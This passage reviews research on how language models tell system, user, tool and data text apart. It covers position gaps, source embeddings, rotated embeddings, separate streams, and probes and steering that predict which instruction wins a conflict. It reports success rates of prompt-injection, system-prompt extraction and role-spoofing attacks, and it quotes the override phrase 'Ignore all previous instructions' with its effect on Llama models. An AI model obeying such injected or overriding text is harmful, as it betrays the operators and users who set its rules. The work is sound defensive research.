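Wang and colleagues found that training on prompts with randomly inserted sentences helped counter one shortcut, but they expected others to replace it because the ordinary chat format gives only a weak signal of role. Instead of adding examples for each new shortcut, their position-enhanced fine-tuning strengthens the signal by adding a gap of d to the position IDs at the boundary between system and user tokens. If the last system token has ID k, the first user token gets k + 1 + d. The order within each role stays the same.

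Applied to the 19-token prompt, the method gives these IDs:

| Tokens | Ordinary IDs | Gap of 256 | Gap of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System role tag | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| "Answer in English." | 3–6 | 3–6 | 3–6 |
| End marker | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| User role tag | 8–10 | 264–266 | 520–522 |
| "Answer in French." | 11–14 | 267–270 | 523–526 |
| End marker | 15 | 271 | 527 |
| Opening of the reply | 16–18 | 272–274 | 528–530 |

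The researchers tried gaps from 64 to 1,024 and chose the size by its error on held-out harmless examples, which gave 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma. They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version that also trained the vectors of the role-tag tokens. The table shows the share of attacks resisted after training on the original harmless examples:

| Test | Llama: ordinary | Llama: trained tags | Llama: gap | Gemma: ordinary | Gemma: trained tags | Gemma: gap |
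|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 93% | 85% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 89% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 33% | 32% | 37% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The large gains on TensorTrust extraction are clearly more than chance. Llama's other results are less consistent. Its score rose from 33% to 37% on the hijacking test, a difference of about 20 of 500 prompts, and fell from 90% to 85% on Gandalf Summarization, a difference of about 6 of 114. Either change could be random variation. Training the role tags did little for either model.

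For Llama, the gap was also less effective than adding swapped examples to the training data, which had brought the model to 96% on TensorTrust extraction and 72% on hijacking without any gap. But the two methods can work together. Among models trained with swapped examples, those with a gap performed better than all the alternatives, including training on inserted sentences, when sentences were inserted before the key instruction. This held for both models and all four tests.

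The gap reduced accuracy only slightly on ordinary inputs. With harmless password entries, Llama's accuracy was 98% without a gap, 97% with a gap of 256 and 96% with a gap of 512, while Gemma's stayed at 100%. But every attack test used some form of password check, so it's unclear how well the method works for other system rules.

### Marker or nearness

In the example, a gap of 256 increases the distance from the last token to "English" from 13 to 269, while "French" stays 5 tokens away. Nearness to the reply can't explain why resistance to user attacks mostly rose. If instructions gained authority by being near the reply, the gap should have strengthened the user's instructions instead.

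The gap could instead mark the source of text, since text on the far side of a large jump in position numbers belongs to the system. Rotary encoding can carry this signal. A pair of dimensions that turns 0.006 radian per token turns almost a quarter circle over a gap of 256 positions, so it can register the jump. A pair that turns 0.0001 radian per token turns only 0.026 radian over the same gap, so heads that use the slowest pairs to match text by meaning can still do so across it.

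However, the gap may strengthen the closeness-to-start shortcut that Wang and colleagues set out to remove. System text stays the same distance from the start, while all user text moves hundreds of positions further away. A model could therefore do better with a gap by treating roughly the first few hundred positions as system text, without learning anything about the boundary. The tests with inserted sentences don't rule this out, because the key instruction is still much closer to the start than the user's text after a handful of sentences are added.

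A system prompt several thousand tokens long would be a harder test. Another test would be to train a model with the gap, then put the gap in the middle of the user's message at test time. If the gap is a marker, the user text before it should gain authority. Wang and colleagues report neither test.

Long user messages also mean that no single distance from the reply can separate system from user text in every prompt. With a gap of 512, the start of a 1,000-token user message is farther from the reply than "English" is in the example. The experiments also had only one boundary. An agent's prompt may have a hundred, and a gap of 512 at each would use 51,200 position IDs.

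### A learned vector for each source

Designs that mark every token avoid the problem of distance. In the simplest, from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, the model learns one vector for each type of source and adds it to the embedding (the initial vector) of every token from that source:

input vector = token embedding + source embedding

The method adds a vector to each token to mark it as one of four types: system, user, data or the model's own output. The word "French" in a user's message would enter the first layer with the user vector already added, so the model would not have to work out who wrote it from a tag several tokens earlier. Wu and colleagues worried that the signal from a few tag tokens would fade over a long text, and that attackers could imitate the tags. For a model with vectors of length 4,096, the method adds only 16,384 trainable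 numbers.

Two versions of Llama-2-13B, one with source embeddings and one with special delimiter tokens, were fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and then tested with four kinds of attack hidden at the end of the data. On average, the version with source embeddings resisted 66% of attacks and the version with delimiters resisted 51%, while the general quality of their answers was about the same. When training included similar attacks, both versions resisted 99% or more.

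Both versions did worse on new attacks that put text at the beginning of the data as well as the end. The version with source embeddings resisted 90% of these attacks, and the version with delimiters resisted 83%. The training attacks had mostly come at the end, so the models may have partly learned where to expect an attack. Source embeddings reduced this weakness but didn't remove it.

In that benchmark, system and user text had the same source type, so it tested whether models prioritise instructions over data, but not whether they prioritise the system prompt over the user. A second benchmark used separate types for system and user text, and source embeddings again improved resistance to attacks, including users' attempts to extract the system prompt. Wu and colleagues did not test multi-turn conversations or models above 13 billion parameters, and they found limited protection against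 attacks adapted to the defence. Wang and colleagues suggested testing source embeddings with their harmless-training method, which would show whether models with these embeddings still rely on task type or closeness to the start of the text.

### Repeating the signal at every layer

A vector added once at the input may weaken as later layers change the residual stream. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore add a source vector in every layer and once more after the last:

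x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + sⱼ(kᵢ)

Here xᵢⱼ is the vector of token i entering layer j, kᵢ is the token's privilege level, and sⱼ holds that layer's learned vector for each level. The paper compares this use of separate vectors in each layer to the change in positional encoding, which early transformers added at the input and rotary encoding applies in every layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs about 400,000 extra parameters, or 0.005% of its size.

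They trained three models on examples with injected instructions. Handwritten attacks almost never succeeded against any version, whether it used delimiters, source embeddings at the input or vectors at every layer. The differences appeared with a stronger attack, which uses the model's own gradients to search for an effective string of 100 tokens. The table gives its success rate after supervised training, so lower is better:

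| Model | Delimiters | Vector at the input | Vector at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |

Under preference training, which teaches the model to prefer the correct reply over the injected one, source vectors at every layer again did best on all three models, with attack success rates of 1.6 to 5.2%. The source vectors also have to be large enough to affect the model. Qwen's internal vectors are much longer than Llama's, and the method worked poorly on Qwen until the researchers started its source vectors at five times the size.

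This study again put system and user instructions on the same level, above data, so it did not test what happens when a system rule conflicts with a user's request. Kariyappa and Suh also tested only single exchanges. Longer conversations matter because, in their later experiment on Gemma, obedience collapsed over eight harmless exchanges. An obvious next question is whether a signal at every layer would prevent that collapse.

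### Rotating the embeddings of data

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) marks data tokens by rotating their embeddings instead of adding a vector. It splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (0.3, 0.8) becomes (−0.8, 0.3). Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. This resembles rotary encoding, but the angle is the same at every position, and the rotation applies to the token's embedding, not to its queries and keys. The rotation adds no trainable parameters, and the model learns what it means during ordinary instruction tuning, without any attacks in the training data.

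The main test places the same extra command either in the instruction or in the data. The separation score is

commands obeyed only in the instruction / all commands obeyed in the instruction.

If a model obeys 80 commands when they appear in the instruction and 20 of those same commands when they appear in the data, it scores 60/80, or 75%. Because the command is the same in both places, a model can't score well by recognising suspicious wording. Across six models, rotation raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 points over versions that used delimiters and a prompt explaining which parts were instructions. Source embeddings did not consistently improve on the same baseline, so their advantage in Wu and colleagues' experiments may depend on the model and on how strong the baseline is.

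Probes offer a possible reason. Zverev and colleagues trained a classifier at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. With either kind of marker, the classifier was perfectly accurate at the input. In later layers, accuracy for source embeddings dropped to about the level of the unmarked model, while accuracy for rotation stayed the highest. This supports Kariyappa and Suh's suspicion that an input signal can fade, but the rotation result shows that some input signals persist.

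The researchers then tested whether the model uses the marker. They took 1,000 prompts with a command hidden in the data and gave only the command's tokens the unrotated embeddings used for instructions. The model obeyed the command almost twice as often, even though the words, their order and their position IDs stayed the same. This shows that a source signal can affect which text a model obeys independently of position. However, this model had trained with the rotation, so the result doesn't show where instruction priority arises in an ordinary chat model.

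Averaged over the models, rotation lowered the success of attacks hidden in data on all four benchmarks, but when the user was the attacker, it clearly helped on only two of four benchmarks. Zverev and colleagues tested only two source types and single exchanges. They suggested other rotations for additional ranks but did not test them.

### A separate stream for each role

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, give the system, user and assistant separate streams instead of joining their messages into one sequence, and number the tokens in each stream from zero. A learned vector, much like a source embedding, identifies each stream. In the running example, "English" and "French" would both have the ID 2, so the reply would be equally far from each and distance could not favour either.

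A new mask replaces the usual one and lets a token at time t attend to tokens in any stream whose time is earlier than t. Later system tokens can therefore attend to earlier user tokens, so the user's text can influence how the model represents the system's rule. This can't happen in an ordinary prompt that begins with the system message. Su and colleagues mention one-way attention between streams as a possible security measure but leave it for future work.

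The researchers trained two models on harmless instructions, each once with a single stream and once with separate streams. Separate streams lowered the success rate of a set of attacks hidden in data from 76% to 42% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 42% for Qwen3-4B. But they barely helped against attempts to extract a password, which still succeeded about 96% of the time for both models. This contradicts the researchers' statement that user tokens in their own stream "structurally cannot override" system instructions, since a model can still follow the wrong source even when the streams make the source clear.

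The comparison also changes the mask, the numbering and the source vector together, so it can't show which of them helped. A smaller experiment on Qwen3-4B varied how the model tells the streams apart. It measured the share of prompts on which the model followed every formatting instruction, using the more lenient of two scoring rules:

| Way of separating the streams | Prompts fully followed |
|---|---|
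| Same numbering, no offset | 34.3% |
| Offset of 128 | 41.8% |
| Offset of 256 | 36.2% |
| Offset of 512 | 37.9% |
| Rotation, as in ASIDE | 42.1% |
| Same numbering plus a learned stream vector | 49.7% |

Every offset beat no offset, but larger offsets were not better, so the model did not simply benefit from more distance between roles. The learned vector did best in this test, though rotation scored 36.4% to its 35.9% under the strict scoring rule. The test is the closest thing to a direct comparison between position gaps and source markers, but it measured only how well the models follow instructions, not which instruction they follow when instructions conflict.

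### How gaps and markers differ

A position gap affects attention scores in every layer, so it does not fade with depth. But it exists only as a distance between two tokens, and the tokens' vectors and the values they pass on do not directly record it. A source marker changes the token's own vector, so feed-forward blocks can use it and values can carry it to later tokens. Its meaning also stays the same regardless of message length. Adding the marker at every layer keeps these advantages and prevents it from fading with depth.

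| Method | Where the source enters | Sources separated in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Position gap | Distances, in every attention block | System, user |
| Source embedding | Token vectors, at the input | System, user, data |
| Layer-wise vectors | Token vectors, at every layer | Instructions, data |
| Rotated embedding | Token vectors, at the input | Instructions, data |
| Separate streams | Token vectors at the input, plus numbering and mask | System, user |

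Users cannot type a position gap or a source vector into a message, so both are harder to forge than a label. But the application has to know where each piece of text came from. If a user pastes a web page into a message, the application will mark the page as user text unless something separates it first.

An architecture can also favour the system prompt without marking other sources. *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (Li, 2026) added blocks that let every token attend to the system prompt separately from the rest of the text. The results were mixed. On *SysBench*, the test of system rules over five turns, the modified Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.6%, against 60.8% for the original model and 42.3% for a control with the same number of added parameters but no special access to the system prompt.

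None of these signals contains a ranking of sources. A source vector can mark a sentence as the user's, but the model has to learn from training whether the user outranks a tool or yields to the system. Most of the experiments taught models the simpler rule of obeying instructions and ignoring commands in data. That rule would be wrong for a chat in which the user may override the style of a reply but not its safety limits.

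The studies also leave open whether marked models still depend on order. Nobody has tested them on Laddha and colleagues' layouts, with the operator's rule first and last and with the contents swapped. The embedding swap by Zverev and colleagues shows that a marker can change the outcome when position is fixed. The reverse experiment would keep the markers fixed and change the position IDs. A model that had learned to rank sources by their markers should keep following the same instruction.

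## Does the model represent early text as system text?

An ordinary chat model receives no source vectors or position gaps, so it can identify roles only from the role tags and what it has learned to infer from the rest of the text. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on prompts with only role tags, the models came to use closeness to the start as a substitute for the system role. Ye and colleagues tested for the same shortcut in gpt-oss-20b, without further training, by measuring whether the model represents text as system text merely because it comes early.

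### Reading a role from a single token

To build their role probes, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and made five copies of every passage. Each copy had the tags of a different role: system, user, reasoning (what a model writes before its answer), assistant or tool. They recorded the residual stream at every token of the passages, leaving out the tags themselves. For each layer, they then trained a linear classifier that gives every role r a probability:

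P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h + bₖ)

Here h is the token's vector, the sum runs over the five roles, and w and b are learned during training. A token's "Systemness" is P(system | h), its "Userness" is P(user | h), and its "Toolness" is P(tool | h). The main results come from the middle layer.

Every passage appears under all five tags, so the probe can't use wording to tell the roles apart. The researchers also controlled for position. Some chat formats put a reasoning block before the answer, which pushes the answer's tokens further back, so they added matching filler in front of the other copies. As a result, early positions didn't predict the system role in the training data. The researchers accepted a probe only if it also identified roles in real conversations, a kind of text it wasn't trained on.

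The five probabilities add up to 1, and there is no option for "none of these". Systemness is 65% if the score inside the exponential is 2 for system and 0 for each of the other four roles, but also if it is 0 for system and −2 for each of the others. High Systemness can therefore mean that a token looks like system text, or only that it looks even less like the other roles.

### Style and tags push in the same direction

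Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a conversation about gardening between a user and gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning had an average reasoning probability of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. They concluded that the model has one internal feature for both text tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning, and that style affects this feature more strongly than tags do.

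A larger test used 200 real conversations and four models. The table gives average probabilities for text written by users, first inside user tags and then inside tool tags:

| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

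Userness stayed above 75% inside tool tags in all four models, whereas it would have fallen to almost zero if tags alone determined it. But percentages near 100 can hide large changes in the odds. In gpt-oss-20b, the odds of "user" over "tool" were at least 2,000 to 1 inside user tags and about 9 to 1 inside tool tags. In the other models, the odds fell by a factor of roughly three to five. These figures are rough because they come from averaged probabilities. They suggest that the tags affect how the models represent the text, but not enough to outweigh its style.

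A linear probe also can't establish that style and tags share a single feature. Suppose the probe reads only the first of two numbers, a tag changes the vector by (1, 0), and a style changes it by (2, 9). Both raise the probe's score, and style raises it more, but most of the style's change is in the second number, which the probe ignores. Something like this may be happening in gpt-oss-20b. In a replication, Mogford compared text in the model's reasoning style with plain rewordings and found that about 95% of the internal difference lay outside the directions the probe uses. Style and tags clearly overlap in what the probe reads, but the rest of the model may distinguish them.

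### A system prompt at token 100

For the position experiment, Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations, removed all the tags and shuffled the turns. At token 100, they inserted gpt-oss-20b's default system prompt, which begins "You are ChatGPT", in its correct system tags. If tags determined Systemness, it should have jumped there.

Untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100% Systemness, and the score then fell almost steadily with position. It did not jump at the real system prompt, which scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. When the researchers put the system prompt at the start instead, Systemness also fell rapidly with position.

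Some researchers infer that position and tags feed the same internal representation of the system role and that position has the stronger effect. This would explain why swapping the contents of the system and user messages often has little effect on a model's behaviour, since the model would represent whichever text comes first as system text under either tag.

The low score is striking because both the tag and the wording pointed to the system role. But the experiment used only one prompt and one model. Ye and colleagues leave other models to future work because training on system prompts varies so much between them. They also say in their project write-up that gpt-oss-20b separates all the roles unusually well, so a probe may give less clear results on other models.

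The inserted prompt was also an unusual input. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents that the chat template of gpt-oss-20b drops any system message that follows a user turn, so the model has probably rarely, if ever, seen one in the middle of a conversation. The inserted prompt's score of 5% may show how the model handles a misplaced tag, and a template that allows late system messages might produce a different result.

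The high scores at the start have another possible explanation. A token near the beginning has few tokens before it, so the model has little evidence about who is speaking. The probe must still divide 100% among five roles, and it may default to "system" when there is little evidence for any of them. As a conversation goes on, it also sounds more like users and assistants, which would lower Systemness even if position itself had no effect. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the position ID and the amount of preceding text rise together. Changing only the IDs, as Wang and colleagues did in their behavioural tests, would separate them.

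If position is the cause, the format of gpt-oss prompts may explain why. In an example prompt from OpenAI, the system message has about 40 words, covering the model's name, the date, the reasoning level and some formatting rules. If most training conversations opened with a similar message, being among the first few dozen tokens would have been an almost perfect sign of system text. That would fit a score that collapses within 100 tokens. Position would be a much less reliable sign in a model whose system prompts range from one line to several thousand words, so the score might fall more slowly or not at all.

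### Does Systemness predict which instruction wins?

Ye and colleagues tested this on 160 prompts from *Control Illusion*, each with one constraint in the system message and a contradictory one in the user message. They recorded gpt-oss-20b's internal vectors before it began its reply and used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict whether it would follow the user's constraint. They scored each predictor by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random case where the model followed the user's constraint above a random case where it followed the system's. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

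| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Systemness-to-Userness ratio | 0.74 |
| Average size of the internal vectors | 0.60 |
| Number of tokens | 0.59 |
| Ratio, with outcomes shuffled | 0.52 |

With 160 cases, an AUC of 0.74 has a margin of error of about 0.08 if the outcomes split evenly, so the ratio probably carries information that prompt length lacks. It is still a modest predictor and misranks about a quarter of pairs of cases with different outcomes.

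The probe might also be predicting the winner from the constraint's wording. Models strongly prefer some of these constraints to others, and a request for lowercase text, for example, might tend to win and also happen to sound more like a user or a system message. A baseline given only which two constraints were in conflict would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The test also doesn't connect position with obedience. The argument requires both that early position leads to high Systemness and that high Systemness leads to authority. The experiment at token 100 bears on the first claim but doesn't measure obedience. The 160 prompts bear on the second, but the system message is always in its normal place. The only predictor related to position is the number of tokens, which did little better than chance, although the prompts may have been too similar in length for it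 to predict much.

A correlation also can't show that the model uses what the probe measures. Mogford tested this for the reasoning role by changing gpt-oss-20b's residual stream along the probe's direction without changing the text. This shifted the probe's reading but hardly affected the model's behaviour. However, a direction Mogford had built specifically to change the behaviour also failed, so the method may have been too weak to detect any causal effect. Replacing the whole internal representation of a passage did change the behaviour, but a random change of the same size did so just as often. The test used only 16 prompts and was inconclusive.

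One of the paper's authors, commenting as charlescye, agreed that the probe's directions are "downstream measurements of the internal role feature" and not its cause. The author added in the same comment that early steering results looked good but proved not to be robust. On this view, Systemness can accurately indicate the internal role feature, even though changing Systemness would not change that feature.

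### What gpt-oss treats as system text

In gpt-oss, the operator's rules go into the developer message. The system message comes before it and sets the reasoning level, background facts such as the knowledge cutoff, and the built-in tools, according to the *Chat Template Description* for XTuner, a toolkit for training models.

The five role probes don't include a developer class. In this model, Systemness therefore measures how much a token resembles a short technical preamble, and a low score for an operator's rule might be correct. The position experiment inserted the preamble, so it didn't test how the model represents developer messages, which normally carry an operator's authority.

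Models' behaviour is a further reason to doubt that early text counts as system text under any tag. *How Language Models Choose Sides* measured how much the system channel adds to an instruction's chance of winning, and found an effect of 0.20 for gpt-oss-20b. If early text already counted as system text, moving an instruction from the user's message to the system channel should add little to its authority. The effect was 0.45 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.02 for Gemma-3-27B, whose template has no separate system role.

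This result is compatible with the probe readings if gpt-oss-20b represents developer messages separately, because a probe without a developer class would miss that. The result is evidence against the broader claim that early text has the system's authority whatever its tag. However, using the system channel also puts a message boundary between the two instructions, which may have its own effect. If the role itself is responsible, either Systemness is not what gives an instruction authority in this model, or other signals can outweigh it.

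### Role information outside the message text

Li and colleagues compared roles in 25 open models without varying position. They placed the same neutral description, 49 to 65 tokens long, in an assistant, user or system message that opened the conversation. In 13 of the models, the internal vectors for the assistant version differed clearly from those for the user and system versions, which were much closer to each other. For comparison, the researchers changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, such as "hospital" to "school". Switching between user and system tags changed the predicted next words only about 1.2 to 2.9 times as much as this did, based on the medians for three groups of models.

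The tag's effect can also fade within a short message. In Qwen3.8-27B, the internal difference between the user and system versions halved from the first third of the text to the last, while the difference between the model's own messages and the others stayed at 99% of its size. This supports Ye and colleagues' view that a system tag has little effect on the words that follow it, and adds evidence from more models with position held constant. But the texts contained no instructions, and a model might separate the two roles more sharply when it has a rule to apply.

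Another of their experiments shows where a model may keep such information. The researchers took the eight directions per layer along which a model's own messages differed most from user messages, and replaced the values along them with those from a user message. After this edit, all six models tested almost entirely stopped identifying their own messages as their own. In the three models where the researchers tried narrower edits (Qwen3.8-27B and both gpt-oss models), the information mattered mainly at the tokens that close the message. The identification didn't depend on small shifts in numbering. When the researchers gave later tokens the same position IDs in both versions, Qwen3.8-27B still identified its own messages as its own with a probability of 79%.

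Ye and colleagues' probes skip those closing tokens. The words of a rule could therefore score low in Systemness while the end marker after them clearly encodes the role, and the model could use that information when generating its reply. So far, the evidence that end markers encode the role comes from the model's own messages, and the system role may work differently.

### Probes trained on whole conversations

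The probes themselves may also be unreliable. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, trained probes on single messages, much as Ye and colleagues did, and called the approach "an inconsistent interpretability tool". They instead trained their own probes on whole conversations in which every message consisted of random tokens, and varied the order of the roles and the length of the messages.

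The researchers tested conversation probes and single-message probes on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, measuring how well each recognised cases in which the model had mistaken tool text for text from another source. The conversation probes caught more than 99% of these cases without a false alarm. The single-message probes did clearly worse, even though the researchers tried more than 100 versions for each model and kept the best.

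Conversations probably help because the role changes partway through. In a single-message example, every token has the same role, so a probe can use anything that distinguishes one whole input from another, whereas in a conversation it has to use what changes at each boundary. Random tokens also have no style that could reveal the role. But the comparison is imperfect because the conversation probes were trained on 86,650 documents and the single-message probes on 250 passages.

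These better probes were trained only to distinguish tool text from user and assistant text. Because their training included no system text, they provide no new measurement of Systemness, which is a serious gap for the question of early text. They do give a reason to distrust single-message probes in general.

### Content cues, structural cues and a circuit that works

Edelman and colleagues divide the cues a model can use to work out who wrote a message into two kinds. Content cues are the style and meaning of the text. For example, a short request probably comes from a user, and a block of structured data from a tool. Structural cues are the tokens around the message that show where it begins and which role it has. The only reliable structural cues are the special tokens that the application alone can insert.

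Using the reliable cues is not difficult. The researchers constructed a transformer with two layers, one attention head in each and vectors of only 12 numbers, which identifies whether the message before a reply came from a user or a tool. It works as follows:

1. In the first layer, the token at position j attends to the token at position k with the score −λ(j − k − 1)². The score is highest for the token immediately before, so each token records whether it directly follows a genuine start marker.
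2. In the second layer, the reply looks for a role word by giving each token j the score κj + β(nⱼ + sⱼ). Here nⱼ is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool" and 0 otherwise, and sⱼ is close to 1 if it follows a genuine start marker.
3. The head reads the role from the token with the highest score.

A role word in a genuine header scores about 2β from the second term, and every other token scores at most about β. If β is large enough, the role words in genuine headers outscore all other tokens, and the term κj gives the latest of them the highest score. In the 19-token prompt from earlier, that is the word "user" at token 9. The same word inside a message would score only β, and so would "assistant" at token 17, which follows a start marker but isn't one of the two role words. With suitable settings, the circuit is provably right for every conversation up to a chosen length, whatever the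 messages contain.

The circuit uses position only to find the previous token and the latest header. Adding 100 to every position does not change the result, because all the scores in the second layer rise by the same amount. A model can therefore need its position mechanism to assign text to the right role and still give no special status to text near the start.

Training doesn't necessarily produce this circuit. A looser version, which doesn't check that a marker is genuine, produces exactly the same internal vectors on ordinary conversations, so ordinary training doesn't favor the strict one. Content cues also work well on such data. When Edelman and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on artificial conversations, the networks first attended mostly to nearby content. After further training on conversations whose content no longer matched the role, they attended to role words instead,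 but still didn't check whether the markers were genuine.

Large models show a similar mixture. The researchers asked them whether the message containing a given snippet was a tool result, in conversations where either the content or the structure was misleading. GPT-5.4 relied more on content and Gemini 3.6 Flash more on structure, though the results varied with the question's wording. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading content raised its accuracy from 0 to 100% where the content was misleading, but to no more than 36% where the structure was.

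The same reasoning applies to position, which Edelman and colleagues did not test as a cue. The system message comes first in ordinary training conversations, so the rules "early text is system text" and "text after a system tag is system text" almost always give the same result. A model could learn either rule or a blend of the two. Prompts that put the system message elsewhere would distinguish them, but gpt-oss-20b's template rules out most such prompts.

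## Reading and steering the outcome of a conflict in the residual stream

Ye and colleagues' Systemness score predicted the winner of a conflict only modestly. A more direct approach is to train a probe to predict whether the model is about to follow the system or the user. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues did this in *How Language Models Choose Sides* and then tried to change the outcome by steering.

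### Eight models and 41 conflicts

Their benchmark contains 41 pairs of constraints that no reply can satisfy together, such as English and Spanish, or bulleted and numbered lists. A program checks which constraint each reply follows. Every pair runs in four conditions:

| Condition | System message | User message |
|---|---|---|
| A | one constraint | task |
| B | none | one constraint, task |
| C | one constraint | opposing constraint, task |
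| D | none | both constraints, task |

In conditions A and B, all eight models obeyed more than 94% of the time, so the constraints themselves are not hard to follow. In condition C, the two constraints alternated in the system message, and the researchers combined 50 tasks with five phrasings for each side. Obedience to the system message ranged from 10% on Llama-3.1-8B to 96% on the best model.

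To isolate the contribution of the system message, the researchers define the System Authority Delta (SAD), using only the plainest phrasing:

SAD = share that follows the system's constraint in C − share that follows the same constraint in D, where it comes first

If a constraint wins 30% of the time from the system message but 50% when it opens a shared user message, its SAD is −0.20. The models fall into three groups:

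| Group | SAD |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Gemma-4-31B +0.45, gpt-oss-20b +0.20, Gemma-4-E4B +0.19 |
| No effect | Gemma-3-27B +0.02, Gemma-4-E2B −0.03 |
| Anti-hierarchy | Qwen2.5-7B −0.15, Llama-3.3-70B −0.26, Llama-3.1-8B −0.29 |

The name of the last group may be misleading. Moving a constraint from D to C also puts a message boundary after it, and in Laddha and colleagues' tests, that boundary alone cut the first line's share of wins by 20 to 61 points. They used different models, but the Llama scores fall within that range, so the boundary could explain them even if the system role doesn't weaken an instruction. For the same reason, the positive scores probably understate how much the role helps.

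The groups also responded differently to phrasing. When the user's message began "Ignore all previous instructions", both Llama models followed the system message at most 2% of the time, but none of the hierarchy models fell that low. An assertive system message raised gpt-oss-20b's obedience by 27 points but barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's.

### Predicting the winner before the reply begins

The researchers chose Llama-3.1-8B for their main probing and steering experiments because it followed system instructions least. They recorded the residual stream at the last prompt token and fitted three kinds of linear probe to 5,000 examples. The system instruction won in half of these examples and the user instruction won in the other half. In the table, μ₊ is the average vector when the system instruction won, μ₋ is the average when the user instruction won, and Σ is the covariance within each group.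 Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Probe | Direction | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | μ₊ − μ₋ | 0.81 (layer 14) |
| Scaled difference in means | Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) | 0.97 (layer 26) |
| Logistic regression | fitted to the labels | 0.92 (layer 20) |

A probe could score well just by recognising which constraints are in the prompt, since models prefer some to others. To test for this, the researchers trained a classifier on four facts about each prompt: the pair of constraints, the two phrasings, and which constraint was in the system message. It reached an accuracy of 0.80 without access to the model's internals. The best probe's accuracy of 0.97 is 17 points above this baseline, and the plain difference in means gains almost nothing over it.

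Even that baseline is probably too weak, because it adds up a separate score for each fact and cannot use combinations of them. Imagine a model that always chooses plain text over JSON and bullets over numbers, whoever asks:

| Pair | First constraint in system message | Second constraint in system message |
|---|---|---|
| JSON / plain text | user wins | system wins |
| Bullets / numbers | system wins | user wins |

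A classifier that adds one score for the pair and another for the assignment can get at most three of these four cases right. A probe that detects the system message's instruction can get all four right, although this imaginary model does not represent priority.

A stricter baseline would predict the usual winner for each combination. *One Skill Takes Over* (Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad, 2026) used such a baseline in a related setting, where a prompt contains two instruction files ("skills") for the same job, such as writing a commit message. In many replies, the model followed only one file and dropped even the compatible rules of the other. When the same pair, in the same order, was in the probe's training data, guessing the usual winner was right 96 to 99% of the time on three small models, and the probe added nothing. On new pairs, the probe did not reliably beat always guessing the first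 file, though the test was weak because it had only 16 pairs.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues' results on two other models also suggest that much of the signal is about content. Their best probes scored 0.95 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 on gpt-oss-20b, well above the baselines. But the Qwen score comes from the last token of the finished reply and the gpt-oss score from the first token of the reply, when the model has already begun to show its choice. Probes trained on one category of constraint and tested on another had an average accuracy of 0.50 on Qwen and 0.56 on gpt-oss, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within a category. A general signal that the system instruction wins should have transferred better between categories.

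Probes trained and tested at the end of the system message were also accurate. Because of the causal mask, the vector there contains nothing about the user's message, so these probes must be predicting the winner from what the system message asks for and how it is phrased.

### Why accurate probes can point in different directions

The three probes for Llama-3.1-8B agree on most examples but have very different directions. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Its absolute value averaged 0.30 between the scaled difference and logistic regression, 0.07 between logistic regression and the plain difference, and 0.02 between the plain and scaled differences. It would average about 0.01 between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

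Suppose two numbers in the residual stream differ between runs where the model follows the system prompt and runs where it follows the user. The first differs by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group, and the second differs by 10, with a standard deviation of 10. The difference in means is (1, 10), which points almost entirely along the second number. Dividing each difference by its variance gives (100, 0.1), which points almost entirely along the first. The scaled direction identifies which instruction won almost perfectly, while the plain one does so about 69% of the time, and the cosine between them is 0.1. If the later layers respond only to the second number, adding the scaled direction will barely change the reply, even though it is the more accurate of the two.

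Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, put this into a formula. For a small push along direction v, the change in the probability of a chosen set of output tokens is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here J describes how changes in the residual stream affect the scores of possible next tokens, and r marks the chosen tokens. The spreads σ and the correlation give more weight to more likely tokens. The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the output. The second, responsiveness, is small when the chosen tokens are almost impossible or almost certain in the current context. The third, alignment, is whether the push favours the chosen tokens over others. In tests on 50 concepts, low capacity cut the effect by 84%, low responsiveness cut it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it.

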